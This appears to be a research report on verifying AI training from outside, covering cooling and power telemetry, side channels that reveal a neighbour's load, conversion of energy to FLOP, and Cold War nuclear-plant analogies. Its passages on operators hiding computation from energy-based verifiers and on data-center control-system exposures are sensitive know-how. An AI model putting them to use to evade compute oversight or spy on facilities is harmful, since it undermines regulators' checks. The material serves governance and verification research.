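Slow load data may sometimes be more useful than a fast trace. Inference for the public slows down at night, when fewer people use it, but reinforcement learning doesn't need to. A site declared as a public chatbot service that draws the same power at 4 am as at 4 pm would deserve a closer look, although overnight batch inference could also explain the steady load.

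### Training without synchronized steps

In asynchronous training, GPUs can continue without waiting for the latest results from all the others. This weakens the signature because their power dips no longer coincide. Suppose a run consists of 100 equal groups of GPUs, each with independent timing. Their combined rhythm would be roughly 10 times (√100) as strong as one group's, compared with 100 times if they all kept in step. The line in the spectrum would therefore have about a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power.

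Kimpson and colleagues' test of other loads included one loosely synchronized training run, whose cadence drifted widely and whose steps slipped out of time. Two of their three classifiers detected it in only 47% and 59% of traces, while the third, which used the shape of the power trace, detected it in all of them. The third result is encouraging, but the simulated run still had a common cadence, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would handle many groups working independently.

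Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training would avoid the large power swings that worry grid operators, but that it can make a model less accurate or slow its learning. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their GPUs synchronized, though better asynchronous methods could weaken it. A run with no common step would leave no line for the detector to follow, and Kimpson and colleagues exclude such runs from their claims.

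## What building-management and cooling telemetry reveals

A training run without synchronized steps may leave no rhythm to detect, but its chips still need power and cooling. The building-management system and the rack-monitoring software together record both. Someone with those records could follow the load of any large run, though they would learn less about what kind of work it was.

### What the systems record

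Data centers differ in how many sensors they have, but a large one usually collects four kinds of readings:

- Power meters measure voltage, current and power on the utility feeds, the generators, the cables to each hall and often each rack.
- The cooling plant reports coolant flow and temperature, pump and fan speed, and the position of its valves.
- Water meters show how much water the cooling towers take in.
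- Alarm logs give the time of each fault, such as a failed pump, hot coolant or a switch to backup power.

*Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) proposes management software for AI data centers that tracks each rack's power and coolant temperature, and speeds up a pump five seconds before an expected surge in load. A log of pump speeds from such a site would reflect the software's load forecasts.

These records can cover long periods. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses readings taken every ten minutes throughout 2023 from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After cleaning, the data covered 95% of the year.

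Others besides the operator see such data. In a leased building, the landlord often runs the power and cooling while the tenant runs the servers. Vercellino and colleagues note that these landlords often have little information about individual racks, and that the largest cloud companies treat their facility loads as business secrets. Maintenance contractors may log in remotely, and equipment makers may receive readings through an online dashboard. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, a security company's study of data-center equipment, describes gateways that send sensor readings to the cloud to help predict breakdowns. The electricity and water utilities have their own meters.

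A buyer of waste heat could also receive cooling telemetry. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites work on using data-center heat for buildings, greenhouses and desalination. A heating company that pays by the megawatt-hour would have to measure the heat it receives.

### From coolant to megawatts

Flow and temperature readings from a coolant loop are enough to calculate how much heat it carries:

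Heat load = mass flow × specific heat × temperature difference

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules for water. If water enters the servers at 30 °C and leaves at 40 °C, each kilogram carries away 41,860 joules. Removing 100 megawatts of heat therefore takes about 2,400 kilograms of water a second. The industry conversion that Epoch AI used for the cooling towers in Omaha is the same equation with the temperature difference fixed at 5.6 °C.

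*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Frontier gives off 8 to 28 megawatts of heat, and that the middle one of its three cooling loops carries 113 to 412 kilograms of water a second. If the lowest flow goes with the lowest load, the equation gives a temperature difference of 17 °C at the bottom of the range and 16 °C at the top. The plant would then be handling 3.5 times as much heat almost entirely by pumping more water. An outsider could follow the load well from the flow alone but would see little change in the temperatures. Pump speed would be a fair substitute for flow as long as the valves didn't move.

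The flow should make it easy to tell an idle machine from a busy one. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) gives Frontier's measured power as 7.4 megawatts when idle and 27.4 at peak.

If two thermometers are each wrong by half a degree in opposite directions, a 10-degree difference can read as 11, which makes the calculated heat load 10% too high. Many loops contain glycol, an antifreeze, and treating a typical 25% mix as pure water overstates the heat load by about 7%. Even liquid-cooled racks use air to cool parts such as memory and power supplies, so an analyst would have to add the heat carried away by air to the heat measured in the coolant.

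Coolant readings measure the heat from the servers directly, so an analyst can work out the site's IT power without guessing its PUE, as they would have to with a grid meter.

### How heat blurs fast changes

Air cooling typically reacts to a change in load within seconds and liquid cooling within minutes, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026). The delay begins at the chip. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models eight GPUs, with the metal and water around them, as a single mass that takes 12,000 joules to warm by one degree. Suppose the GPUs give off 5,600 watts, and the coolant keeps this mass 10 °C warmer than the incoming water. The mass then loses 560 watts for each degree, which gives the time it takes to respond:

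Time constant = 12,000 ÷ 560 = 21 seconds

After a sudden change in load, the temperature gets 63% of the way to its new level in 21 seconds and 95% of the way in about a minute. Faster swings mostly disappear. For a sine-shaped swing with frequency f and a time constant τ, the share that reaches the coolant is

Share remaining = 1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

| Time for one cycle | Share remaining | What is left of a 3 °C swing |
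|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.7% | 0.02 °C |
| 20 seconds | 15% | 0.4 °C |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 2.9 °C |

The pipes and heat exchangers add more delay, especially at a large site. If the loop of a 100-megawatt site holds 500 cubic meters of water, water flowing at 2,400 kilograms a second takes three and a half minutes to go around it.

Coolant readings taken every minute could show when a training run starts and ends. They could probably also show the ten-minute recoveries that Meta described for failures on 100,000 GPUs. A three-minute stall would show up more faintly, and a one-second training step would not show up at all.

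The power meters in the same building have no such delay. If the software stored two or more readings a second from a hall's supply cable, the method for finding the rhythm of synchronous training could work on those readings. In records like Frontier's, which have one reading every ten minutes, the readings are far too infrequent for that.

### Water use

At a site with evaporative cooling towers, water use is a slower measure of the load. At the 40 kilograms of water a second needed to carry away 100 megawatts, a site evaporates roughly 3,500 cubic meters a day. The site takes in more than that, because evaporation leaves minerals behind and operators have to drain some of the water before they build up:

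Water taken in = evaporation × n ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the ratio of the mineral concentration in the tower water to that in the fresh supply. The 100-megawatt site takes in about 4,300 cubic meters of water a day if n is 5, and 5,200 if n is 3. An analyst who assumed 5 when the true figure was 3 would overestimate the site's power at 120 megawatts.

The weather causes larger errors. On a cold day, much of the heat leaves by warming the air instead of evaporating water. If evaporation carries 90% of the heat in July and 60% in January, water use falls by a third with no change in computing. Chillers raise summer water use further because their compressors add heat that the towers must also remove. A chiller that uses one unit of electricity to move five units of heat would increase the towers' heat load by 20%. Summit, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge, needs chilled water for only about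 20% of the year, mostly in hot and humid months, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026).

Comparing the same month in two years removes some of the seasonal variation in water use. But a 90-day training run would appear in only three or four monthly water bills, and a site with dry coolers would use almost no water for cooling.

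### Reading a neighbor's load

In a shared data center, a tenant may be able to estimate the other tenants' load without seeing the landlord's records. The best-known research on this, by Shaolei Ren and his colleagues, predates today's AI clusters. They studied whether a hostile tenant could tell when its neighbors were busy, and so when the shared power supply was easiest to overload.

*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) simulated a 200-kilowatt room in which one tenant spied on its neighbors. The spy had six racks, each with a temperature sensor, and the neighbors had 42. Some of the neighbors' hot exhaust drifted into the spy's racks, taking up to 100 seconds to arrive. The spy estimated the neighbors' total power from the temperatures and a rough model of the airflow, with an average error of about 3%.

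That figure overstates how well the method worked, because much of the load never changed. After an artificial spike in power, the estimate took up to 15 minutes to recover. The spy caught 54% of the periods when an overload was possible, and about half of its alarms were false. Barriers that keep hot exhaust away from other racks made the results worse, though they were still better than chance. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar detection rate, just over 50%, using server fan noise.

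Voltage worked better. For *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (2018), Islam and Ren connected 13 real servers to one power distribution unit and ran them for 12 hours. Circuits in a server's power supply switch on and off tens of thousands of times a second and leave a faint voltage ripple on the shared wiring. The ripple grows as the server draws more power. Its strength tracked the power use of the three neighboring tenants with a delay of about one second and correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Different models of power supply switch at different frequencies, so the researchers could also tell the tenants apart.

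The ripple showed when power rose and fell, but not its value in watts. The neighbors' servers had a combined limit of only 1.3 kilowatts. Islam and Ren worked out equations for the three-phase wiring that large data centers use.

No public study appears to have repeated these experiments in a shared AI cluster, and the results may not carry over. Liquid cooling removes most of the heat through pipes, so fans do less work. Islam and Ren list direct-current distribution as a defense against the voltage method, and AI data centers are starting to adopt it to save energy. A company that trains a very large model also often occupies the whole building. Tenants who share a coolant loop might learn something from small changes in its temperature, but the plant's controls are designed to keep that temperature steady.

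Recent work on AI chips has concentrated on power. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) mention antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the rack as sensors an inspector could use, but they tested only power draw and left the others for later work.

### Documented exposures

Claroty examined more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centers. Of the 174,577 that ran power, cooling and other building functions, only 0.4% were directly reachable from the internet. Another 18% communicated with a system that had a risky internet connection. Among the units that distribute power to the racks, that share was 41%.

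Being one step away doesn't mean an outsider can get in, and Claroty sells protection against this risk. Its counts also vary, with one part of the study covering 39,335 building-management devices and another 66,395. Still, 88% of those devices used protocols that Claroty considers insecure. The most common protocol, BACnet, usually sends readings unencrypted, so an intruder on the network might be able to read them without breaking into each device.

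TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports 6,300 internet-reachable control devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. This is much weaker evidence because TrendAI took the locations from internet providers' registration records, which often place a whole block of addresses at a city center. TrendAI acknowledges that the devices could belong to nearby offices.

In 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned of flaws in Schneider Electric's Data Center Expert, which monitors power and cooling equipment. NIST's *CVE-2026-8045* (2026) records another flaw in Data Center Expert that could let someone with a user account read files on its server. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) included Data Center Expert and the building-control system WebCTRL in a March list of CISA advisories, and its February list included Johnson Controls' Metasys. These notices show that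 the products had flaws, but they aren't evidence that anyone used those flaws to steal a data center's readings.

No public report appears to describe anyone stealing cooling records to follow a training run. The closest reported case is from April 2026. According to Claroty, the threat-intelligence company Vecert said that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data center called STOR and the power-equipment supplier Alpha Technologies, and had taken energy and monitoring data. The attackers claimed access to 120,000 backup power units on 6,000 networks. Nothing in the account links the data to AI training.

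### Compared with satellites and grid data

Building records would tell an outsider more than a heat image or a utility meter, but they are harder to get.

| Source | Smallest part of the site it shows | How often | Includes power generated on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite heat image | a building or group of chillers | once per usable pass | yes, but only as heat |
| Utility meter | usually the whole site | seconds to 15 minutes | no |
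| Coolant readings | a hall, sometimes a rack | about a minute at best | yes |
| Rack and hall power meters | a rack | as often as the software stores them | yes |
| Water bills | the whole site | monthly | yes, but only as heat |

The last column matters most at a site that generates its own electricity, like Colossus 2. Coolant flow there would rise and fall with the servers' load even if no grid meter recorded that load. Building records can also show which halls are busy, and they aren't distorted by cloud cover or by a chiller that happens to be off.

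Satellite monitoring doesn't require anyone at the site to cooperate or make a mistake. An operator can't stop a satellite from passing overhead, whereas it can cut off a vendor's access in an afternoon.

### Limiting the leak

Keeping the control systems on a separate network is the most basic protection. CISA advises operators to minimize the network exposure of all control devices, and Claroty recommends dividing the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. The drawback is that contractors can no longer log in whenever they like and may have to come to the site or use a connection that staff open for each job.

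Operators can also give fewer outsiders access. An FBI and CISA fact sheet, which CERT@VDE lists under September 23, 2026, covers the risks of outside companies that install and integrate control systems. A company that services pumps needs fault codes and vibration readings but rarely needs power readings for every rack.

When a vendor does need operating data, the operator can send averages after a delay. In the earlier example of a 300-megawatt site, a three-minute stall would lower the daily average by less than half a megawatt. Daily averages would still clearly show the start of a 90-day run, and a month's delay would only postpone its discovery. Leaving out coolant flow and total power would hide more, though a long list of pumps with their running hours could still give a rough idea of the load. Urgent alarms have to go out immediately, because a vendor who learns of a failing pump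 a month later can't prevent the breakdown.

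## Turning power into an estimate of training computation

A power meter or a coolant loop can show how much energy a site used, but rules on AI training are usually based on computation. A US executive order that is no longer in force required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson and colleagues note. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. To find out whether a site could have crossed one of these thresholds, an analyst must convert joules into operations (FLOP).

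### The conversion

Two formulas are enough:

Training computation = facility energy ÷ PUE × share used for training × operations per joule

Operations per joule = peak operations per second × utilization ÷ power per chip

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule.

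Suppose a data center full of Nvidia H100s draws 100 megawatts for 90 days. Its PUE is 1.2, and it does nothing but train one model.

1. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the site uses 7.78 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 216 gigawatt-hours.
2. Dividing by the PUE leaves 6.48 × 10¹⁴ joules for the computers.
3. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training on that chip. At 40% utilization it does 396 trillion. If each chip accounts for 1,050 watts, that is 377 billion operations per joule.
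4. Multiplying the last two results gives about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figure of 1,050 watts per chip comes from an eight-GPU server that Latif and colleagues measured. The server drew 8.4 kilowatts in their hardest stress test, although its manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kilowatts. An analyst who used the rating would assume 1,275 watts per chip and estimate 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18% less than the measured draw gives.

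Real training draws slightly less power than the stress test. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* gives an average of 7.67 kilowatts for each of 64 servers training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, close to the 7.92 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured in training. But a site also powers network switches and storage, for which Epoch AI adds 14%. These two corrections nearly cancel: with 990 watts per chip and the added 14%, the estimate is 2.3 × 10²⁶.

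Training computation can also be estimated from energy per token. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that training GPT-3 on 128 H100s takes 3.63 joules of utility electricity per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a common rule of thumb is that each token needs six operations per parameter. The example site's electricity would then be enough to process 2.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens, using 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is within 10% of the first estimate, partly by luck. Their benchmark's 54% utilization should have made the result much higher, but this was partly offset because they assumed a higher PUE and apparently more power per chip.

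### Newer chips do more with each joule

Many of the largest clusters in late 2026 use Nvidia's GB200. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with about 83,000 of these GPUs and a power budget of 150 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including the network, storage and the racks that cool the servers. At the power limit Meta chose when it planned the site, it expected each GB200 to do 2.4 times as much training work as an H100.

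At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the 100-megawatt example site could run about 46,000 GB200s. If each does 2.4 times the work of the H100s in the first calculation, the total after 90 days is 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Comparing this total with the first calculation understates the improvement, because the 1,050 watts for the H100 left out the network and storage. Meta calculated that 108,000 H100s would fit in the same 150 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. At that power per chip, the H100 site would perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half as much as the GB200 site.

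The number format matters even more. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200's peak as 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and twice that at 4 bits. At 40% utilization and 8 bits, the site would do 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So the same 216 gigawatt-hours could correspond to 2.4 × 10²⁶ or 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the hardware and how the developer has set up the training.

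### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the H100 example at a time. The ranges come from published figures and are meant to be plausible, not extreme.

| Input | Range | Estimate, in 10²⁶ FLOP | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.52 | 2.7 to 1.9 | Google's average and the industry average |
| Power per chip | 0.96 to 1.39 kW | 2.7 to 1.8 | GPT-3 training measurements and Meta's budget |
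| Utilization | 34% to 54% | 2.1 to 3.3 | Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmarks |
| Chip and number format | H100 at 16 bits to GB200 at 8 bits | 2.4 to 7.2 | Calculation above |
| Share of the computing that went to one run | 18% to 100% | 0.4 to 2.4 | Olmo 3 and the original assumption |

Errors in the first three inputs matter fairly little. Even if all three are off in the same direction, the estimate stays between 1.2 and 4.0 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ threshold. Independent errors would partly cancel, narrowing the range to roughly 1.6 to 3.1 × 10²⁶.

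The last two rows can greatly change the answer. An analyst may learn the type of chip from sales records or company statements, but the share is harder to find out. A site that split its GPU time as the Olmo 3 project did, with 82% going to development work, would have put only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into its final models.

All of this assumes a metered energy total, not a capacity estimate based on cooling equipment, which would add its own error.

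Utilization has the widest range of the first three inputs because it depends so much on software. Patel and Nishball report that it rose from 34% to 54% on the same H100s during 2024. Very large runs usually do worse than benchmarks. Meta reached 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in a later stage that used longer texts. About 40% is a good starting estimate for an analyst without inside information, but frontier developers usually keep their current figures secret.

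A power reading is a poor guide to utilization. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compares two recent Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300. The B300 drew 92% of its rated power while training one image model and 46% while training another. Running the second model to classify images, the B200 processed 17.3 images per joule and the newer B300 only 7.6. The researchers suspect the cause is immature software or delays in starting each small calculation. Large language models probably behave more like the first image model, which keeps the chip busy, but a cluster of new chips could still use far more energy per operation than one would calculate from the chips' data sheet.

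Operators also change the conversion from power to computation for ordinary business reasons. According to Ardestani and colleagues, cutting the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 900 watts would slow training by 12% while saving 25% of the chip's power, so the chip would do 17% more work per joule. Power smoothing has the opposite effect when it relies on filler work, as Meta's version does. In the earlier example of a load that alternates between 35 and 7 megawatts, filling the gaps completely would raise the average from 26.6 to 35 megawatts, so the site would use 32% more energy for the same training.

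The choice of meter also affects the estimate. Meta found that the power sensors in its racks consistently read too high, so it corrects their readings against sensors on the panels that feed several racks. An inspector who relied on the rack sensors alone would overestimate the computation.

### When a site's energy isn't one run's energy

The formula gives the computation done at a site, while the thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model. These amounts are equal only if the site works on one training run and that run uses no other site.

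Many sites do several kinds of work at once. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes its Fairwater data centers as handling pre-training (the main run, on a very large dataset), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data. Software moves these jobs around the linked sites to keep the GPUs busy. An outsider with only a monthly energy total could not tell how much went to each kind of work. More frequent power readings might help to identify the pre-training.

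Failed runs also use energy. Patel and Nishball estimate that one successful GPT-3 run on H100s would now use about as much electricity as 19 US households use in a year. They say AI training uses much more than such figures suggest because of the many experiments and failed runs. If a developer abandons a run after 60 days and starts again, it has used 60 days of electricity on a model that will never be released, and an observer can't distinguish that electricity from a successful run's by meter readings alone.

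Short interruptions cause smaller errors, because idle chips draw less power. Meta's improved system for 100,000 GPUs spent 80% of its time on training, so multiplying the number of chips by the number of days would overestimate the computation by 25%. If the servers idle at about a quarter of their normal power during the other 20%, an estimate based on metered energy would be only about 6% too high. For a system that trained just 44% of the time, the energy-based estimate would be about 30% too high.

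The opposite problem is a run that spans several sites. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager says that a network of sites supports one training job. The 150-megawatt Meta data center consists of five buildings and is part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster.

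Some years ago, Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were planning similar arrangements, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. The practice seems to be spreading because developers can't get enough electricity in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on the networks to connect the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how a developer might plan a 10-gigawatt run and concludes that spreading it over several sites need not make training much slower or construction much more expensive, though the engineering is more complex.

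If the example run drew 60 megawatts at one campus and 40 at another, the first would account for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second for just under 1.0 × 10²⁶. An analyst who looked only at the second campus would place the run below the 10²⁶ threshold, although the whole run is well above it. Adding the two estimates is correct only if both campuses are training the same model. Simultaneous swings in their loads would be good evidence of that, but few people outside the grid companies could check for them.

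### If the operator is honest

A cooperative operator can supply most of the uncertain inputs: the chips, the number format, the utilization and the jobs that ran. Metered energy is then a check on the operator's FLOP count. A reported total of 2 × 10²⁶ would fit the energy of the H100 example, while a total of 2 × 10²⁵ would suggest a mistake or a large amount of other work.

Small experiments suggest that calibration could make this check fairly precise. An estimator for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and robots, used power and memory activity to infer the computation in simulated training jobs. After calibration on jobs with a known number of FLOP, its estimates for other jobs were off by 4.5% on average.

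A follow-up on two V100s, data-center GPUs from 2017, covered 88 training setups. An estimator that used power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding readings of memory activity and traffic between the GPUs raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that combined all the readings reduced it to 10.4%. These results are encouraging for such a simple method, but the tests used only one or two GPUs, relied on the chips' own power sensors, and included only jobs that kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a large cluster.

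*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* presents a model that predicts an H100 server's average power from its computation, with an error of 11.4%, compared with 27 to 37% for methods based on the manufacturer's rating. Using the model in reverse, to estimate computation from power, would be hard because power levels off once the GPUs are busy. The servers training GPT-3 did about 41 times as much computation in each training step as a group of eight servers fine-tuning Llama 70B, yet they drew almost the same power, 7.67 kilowatts per server compared with 7.73. An analyst therefore also needs to know how fast the chips were working.

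### If the operator is deceptive

The V100 experiment also included jobs designed to mislead the estimator. The median error rose to about 25% in the most effective case, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network, the most accurate version on ordinary jobs, was also the easiest to mislead. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, so a determined operator with more resources might well produce larger errors.

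*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, examines how bad this problem could get in principle. In its scenario, an operator declares some work, and a verifier measures the total energy to work out whether anything else ran. This is hard because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold spread. Most of that spread came from the number format, but even with 16-bit numbers, the most energy-intensive operations used twice as much energy as the least intensive. The same energy total can therefore correspond to many different amounts of work.

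They define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same time if it ran the declared kind of work at full speed. A β of 0.5 means that the verifier could miss half a machine's worth of work. β is the smaller of two limits:

Energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C)

Capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

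The terms are:

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs per operation of the declared work.
- r_hidden is the lowest plausible energy cost per operation of the hidden work.
- ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead, meaning the energy the machine would use without doing any computation.
- C is the number of operations the machine could do in the period at full speed.
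- γ is the chip's peak speed for the hidden work divided by its peak speed for the declared work.

The energy limit grows with h, because a larger declared workload leaves more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used. The capacity limit shrinks as h grows, because a busier machine has less time for other work. β is therefore largest where the two limits are equal.

For the A100, r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10 and r_hidden is 0.51. The overhead term is 0.26, and γ is 2. When h is 0.42, the energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. In the worst case, the verifier therefore can't rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. β can exceed 1 because the chip is faster with some number formats than with others.

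The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that a real operator might not be able to reach, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at once. To find out how much of the gap is real, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. One job in each pair did only the declared work, and the other also did undeclared work amounting to as much as 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too large for a verifier to enforce a limit on computation with an energy meter alone.

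Additional checks and assumptions bring the bound down:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also repeats the declared work on its own hardware to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip was warm and ready to work throughout | 0.059 |

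The biggest practical obstacle is in the second row. Repeating the work helps only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because the energy used depends on the chip's clock speed and voltage. No deployable method can yet determine that speed from outside, and without it β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect the clock signal. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater would want to run, which a verifier might find reasonable but can't confirm with a meter.

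The exact values may not apply to a modern data center because they come from A100s, an older chip, and were measured with the chip's own energy counter instead of a meter on the supply cable. An external meter would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the uncertainty. The bound holds only if the declared work really ran, and there is no version yet for a whole facility. However, Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy, and a verifier who also studied how the power changed over time could probably do better.

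Applying the A100 figures to the H100 example gives a rough sense of scale. The site's declared 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used 40% of its capacity, so its full capacity was 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A β of 1.16 would leave room for up to 7 × 10²⁶ hidden FLOP, almost three times the declared run. With every check in place, β would fall to 0.059, leaving room for up to 3.6 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP, which is still more than three times the European threshold.

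Energy is more useful for ruling out very large runs at small sites. If a site with H100s used only 5 megawatts for the same 90 days, it could have done at most about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, even at the chips' full 8-bit speed. A verifier who was sure of the chip type could therefore rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP run at that site alone, whatever the operator said.

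## How electricity and heat gave away secret nuclear plants

During the Cold War, analysts used the electricity consumption and heat output of a rival's plants to estimate how much bomb material the rival was making. Later evidence confirmed some estimates and exposed large gaps in others, so we can test the method on these cases, which we can't yet do for AI training.

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually high share of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant stands out mainly by its electricity use, and a plutonium reactor by its heat. The early large enrichment plants mostly used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, and a big plant could draw more than 1,000 megawatts. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and the more heat a reactor releases, the more plutonium it makes.

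### Oak Ridge and Hanford

The United States built its first large nuclear plants in secret during the Second World War. According to an oral history from the Nuclear Museum, planners chose Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could supply it with electricity. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, put the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Y-12 National Security Complex's *A brief overview of some historical details of Oak Ridge, part 2* (2013) explains that these reactors used water for cooling, while the earlier reactor at Oak Ridge used air. The water came from the Columbia River and went back into it warm, so Hanford needed no steaming cooling towers.

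Oak Ridge is often said to have used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, a share that would seem impossible to hide. Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, made this claim in 1987. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* repeats the figure.

The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the claim against wartime records and found the true share was about 0.9%. In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 megawatts. The country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in a typical month. Reed suspects that Nichols meant the share of TVA's capacity, which was 2,507 megawatts, because Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 megawatts.

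An enemy who saw only national totals would have had to notice a change of less than 1% while factories across the country were expanding for the war. The change would have been far easier to spot in TVA's records, because a single new customer was using the equivalent of 11% of the system's capacity.

From June 1943, the US Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. No public account appears to describe Germany or Japan inferring the purpose of the US plants from their electricity use or warm water, but it is unclear whether either country tried. The Soviet Union had a more direct source, the spy Klaus Fuchs. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, German scientists who had worked on the Soviet program described its theory of gaseous diffusion, and CIA analysts recognized it from Fuchs's wartime papers.

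### A censored photograph of the Urals power network

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst, helped apply the method to the Soviet Union. His article *The Decryption of a Picture*, which was secret until the CIA released it in 1994, describes three atomic sites in the Urals. Kyshtym made plutonium and Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. The CIA didn't know what the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for.

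CIA economists tried to estimate the sites' electricity use by subtracting ordinary users' consumption from the region's estimated generation. A small percentage error in ordinary consumption becomes a large one in the remainder. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts. If ordinary users took 5,000 of that, a 5% error in their consumption would be 250 megawatts, more than the CIA's eventual estimate for all of Kyshtym.

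Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, traced the transmission lines and power stations near each site to find out how much electricity was reaching it.

In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the previous month's issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. It was of the control room in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals power network, with a large diagram of the network on the wall. Somebody had taped over the names and meters, and the edge of the picture cut off part of the diagram. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room. He didn't know which way was north on the diagram, or whether its dots stood for generators, transformers or switches.

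Reeves first identified one long panel as the Kama hydroelectric station. The station's 24 small generators explained the panel's length, and the lines leaving it matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk. Reeves followed those lines across the board to the substation, and then other lines from there to more stations.

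Reeves could also test his reading of the dots. A British delegation had visited two of the region's power stations in 1957 and reported eight generators at one and five at the other. The panels he had matched to those stations had eight and five dots, respectively.

Reeves needed another three months to understand the details, and two more to work out what they implied. He later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 accounts from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

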